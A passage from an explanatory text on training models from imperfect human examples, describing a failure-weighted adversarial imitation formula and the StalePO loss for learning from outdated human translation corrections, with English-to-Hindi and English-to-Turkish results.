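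$$p_{\text{failure}}(y) = \frac{p_{\text{learner}}(y) - \eta\, p_{\text{expert}}(y)}{1 - \eta}$$

Suppose the expert always gives the good answer, the learner gives it 80% of the time, and the developer correctly sets $\eta$ to 0.8. The formula then treats exactly the bad answers as failures. Training therefore doesn't push the scorer to mark down the learner's good answers or to pick up irrelevant differences between them and the expert's. In Xu and Denil's tests, on a standard benchmark and two robotic manipulation tasks, this method worked far better than ordinary adversarial imitation.

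The learner is now trained to succeed at the task, so it could become more reliable than the expert. But the method depends heavily on good human examples. The writers in the earlier example give the good answer only 60% of the time. If $\eta$ is set to 0.5 for them, every answer the formula classes as a failure is a good one, and a scorer trained on that result would learn the opposite of what the developer wanted. Robot tasks also have clear successes and failures, whereas the share of a model's essays that count as good is hard to define, let alone estimate. The method therefore suits carefully checked human responses better than a large collection of uncertain quality.

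In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to use human writing that is no longer as good as the model's. They work on translation at Amazon, where people had corrected the output of older translation systems. A corrected translation is usually better than the original, so the preference label is right. But the company's newer model may translate the same sentence better than either. The old corrections are still useful on a few points, such as following the style guide.

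Training the new model to imitate the corrections would also teach it their weaknesses. StalePO instead lowers the probability of *both* old translations, and lowers the uncorrected one more. In simplified form, the loss for one sentence is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sigma(s_c) - \sigma(s_c - s_r) + \kappa \max\big(0,\, -g(x, y_b)\big).$$

Here $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the scores of the corrected and uncorrected translations, and $y_b$ is the new model's own translation from before training. The first term pushes the corrected translation down, and the second keeps it ahead of the uncorrected one. The third is an anchor of strength $\kappa$ that applies only if the model becomes less likely to produce $y_b$. The scores also include a measure of how far the model's predictions have moved at each step of the sentence, which discourages large changes where nothing needed correcting.

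The researchers tested this on a model with 120 billion parameters. For English-to-Hindi translation, they used another model to select about 24,000 corrections that improved style or punctuation. They then had a model from a different developer judge what share of translations passed all seven of their quality checks.

| Training on the old corrections | Change in the share passing every check |
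|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +1.8 points |
| DPO | −0.4 points |
| StalePO without the step-by-step measure | +7.4 points |
| StalePO | +14.9 points |

Professional translators checked 2,000 of the Hindi segments and found a gain of 13.8 points. Style and fluency got much better, but the share passing the accuracy check fell by 5.4 points in the model judge's ratings and 3.5 in the translators', mainly because the translation model left some phrases untranslated. For English to Turkish, where the researchers didn't select the corrections, the gain was 4.6 points, and no translators checked it.

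Dhaipule and colleagues also scored the Hindi translations by their similarity to the human corrections. On BLEU, a standard measure of overlapping words, supervised fine-tuning gained 8.4 points and StalePO lost about one point. A developer choosing by BLEU would have ranked StalePO last of the methods tested, although it improved quality most. The style guide called for conversational Hindi, such as a form of "enter" borrowed from English, where the old corrections used a more formal word.

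StalePO can train a model to surpass the human text because the model never has to match it, but the model can improve only where that text is still better. If the new model is better on every point, it can learn nothing more from the old corrections. If the corrections are better throughout, Dhaipule and colleagues recommend ordinary methods that imitate them. A developer has to compare the corrections with the new model's translations to know which case applies.
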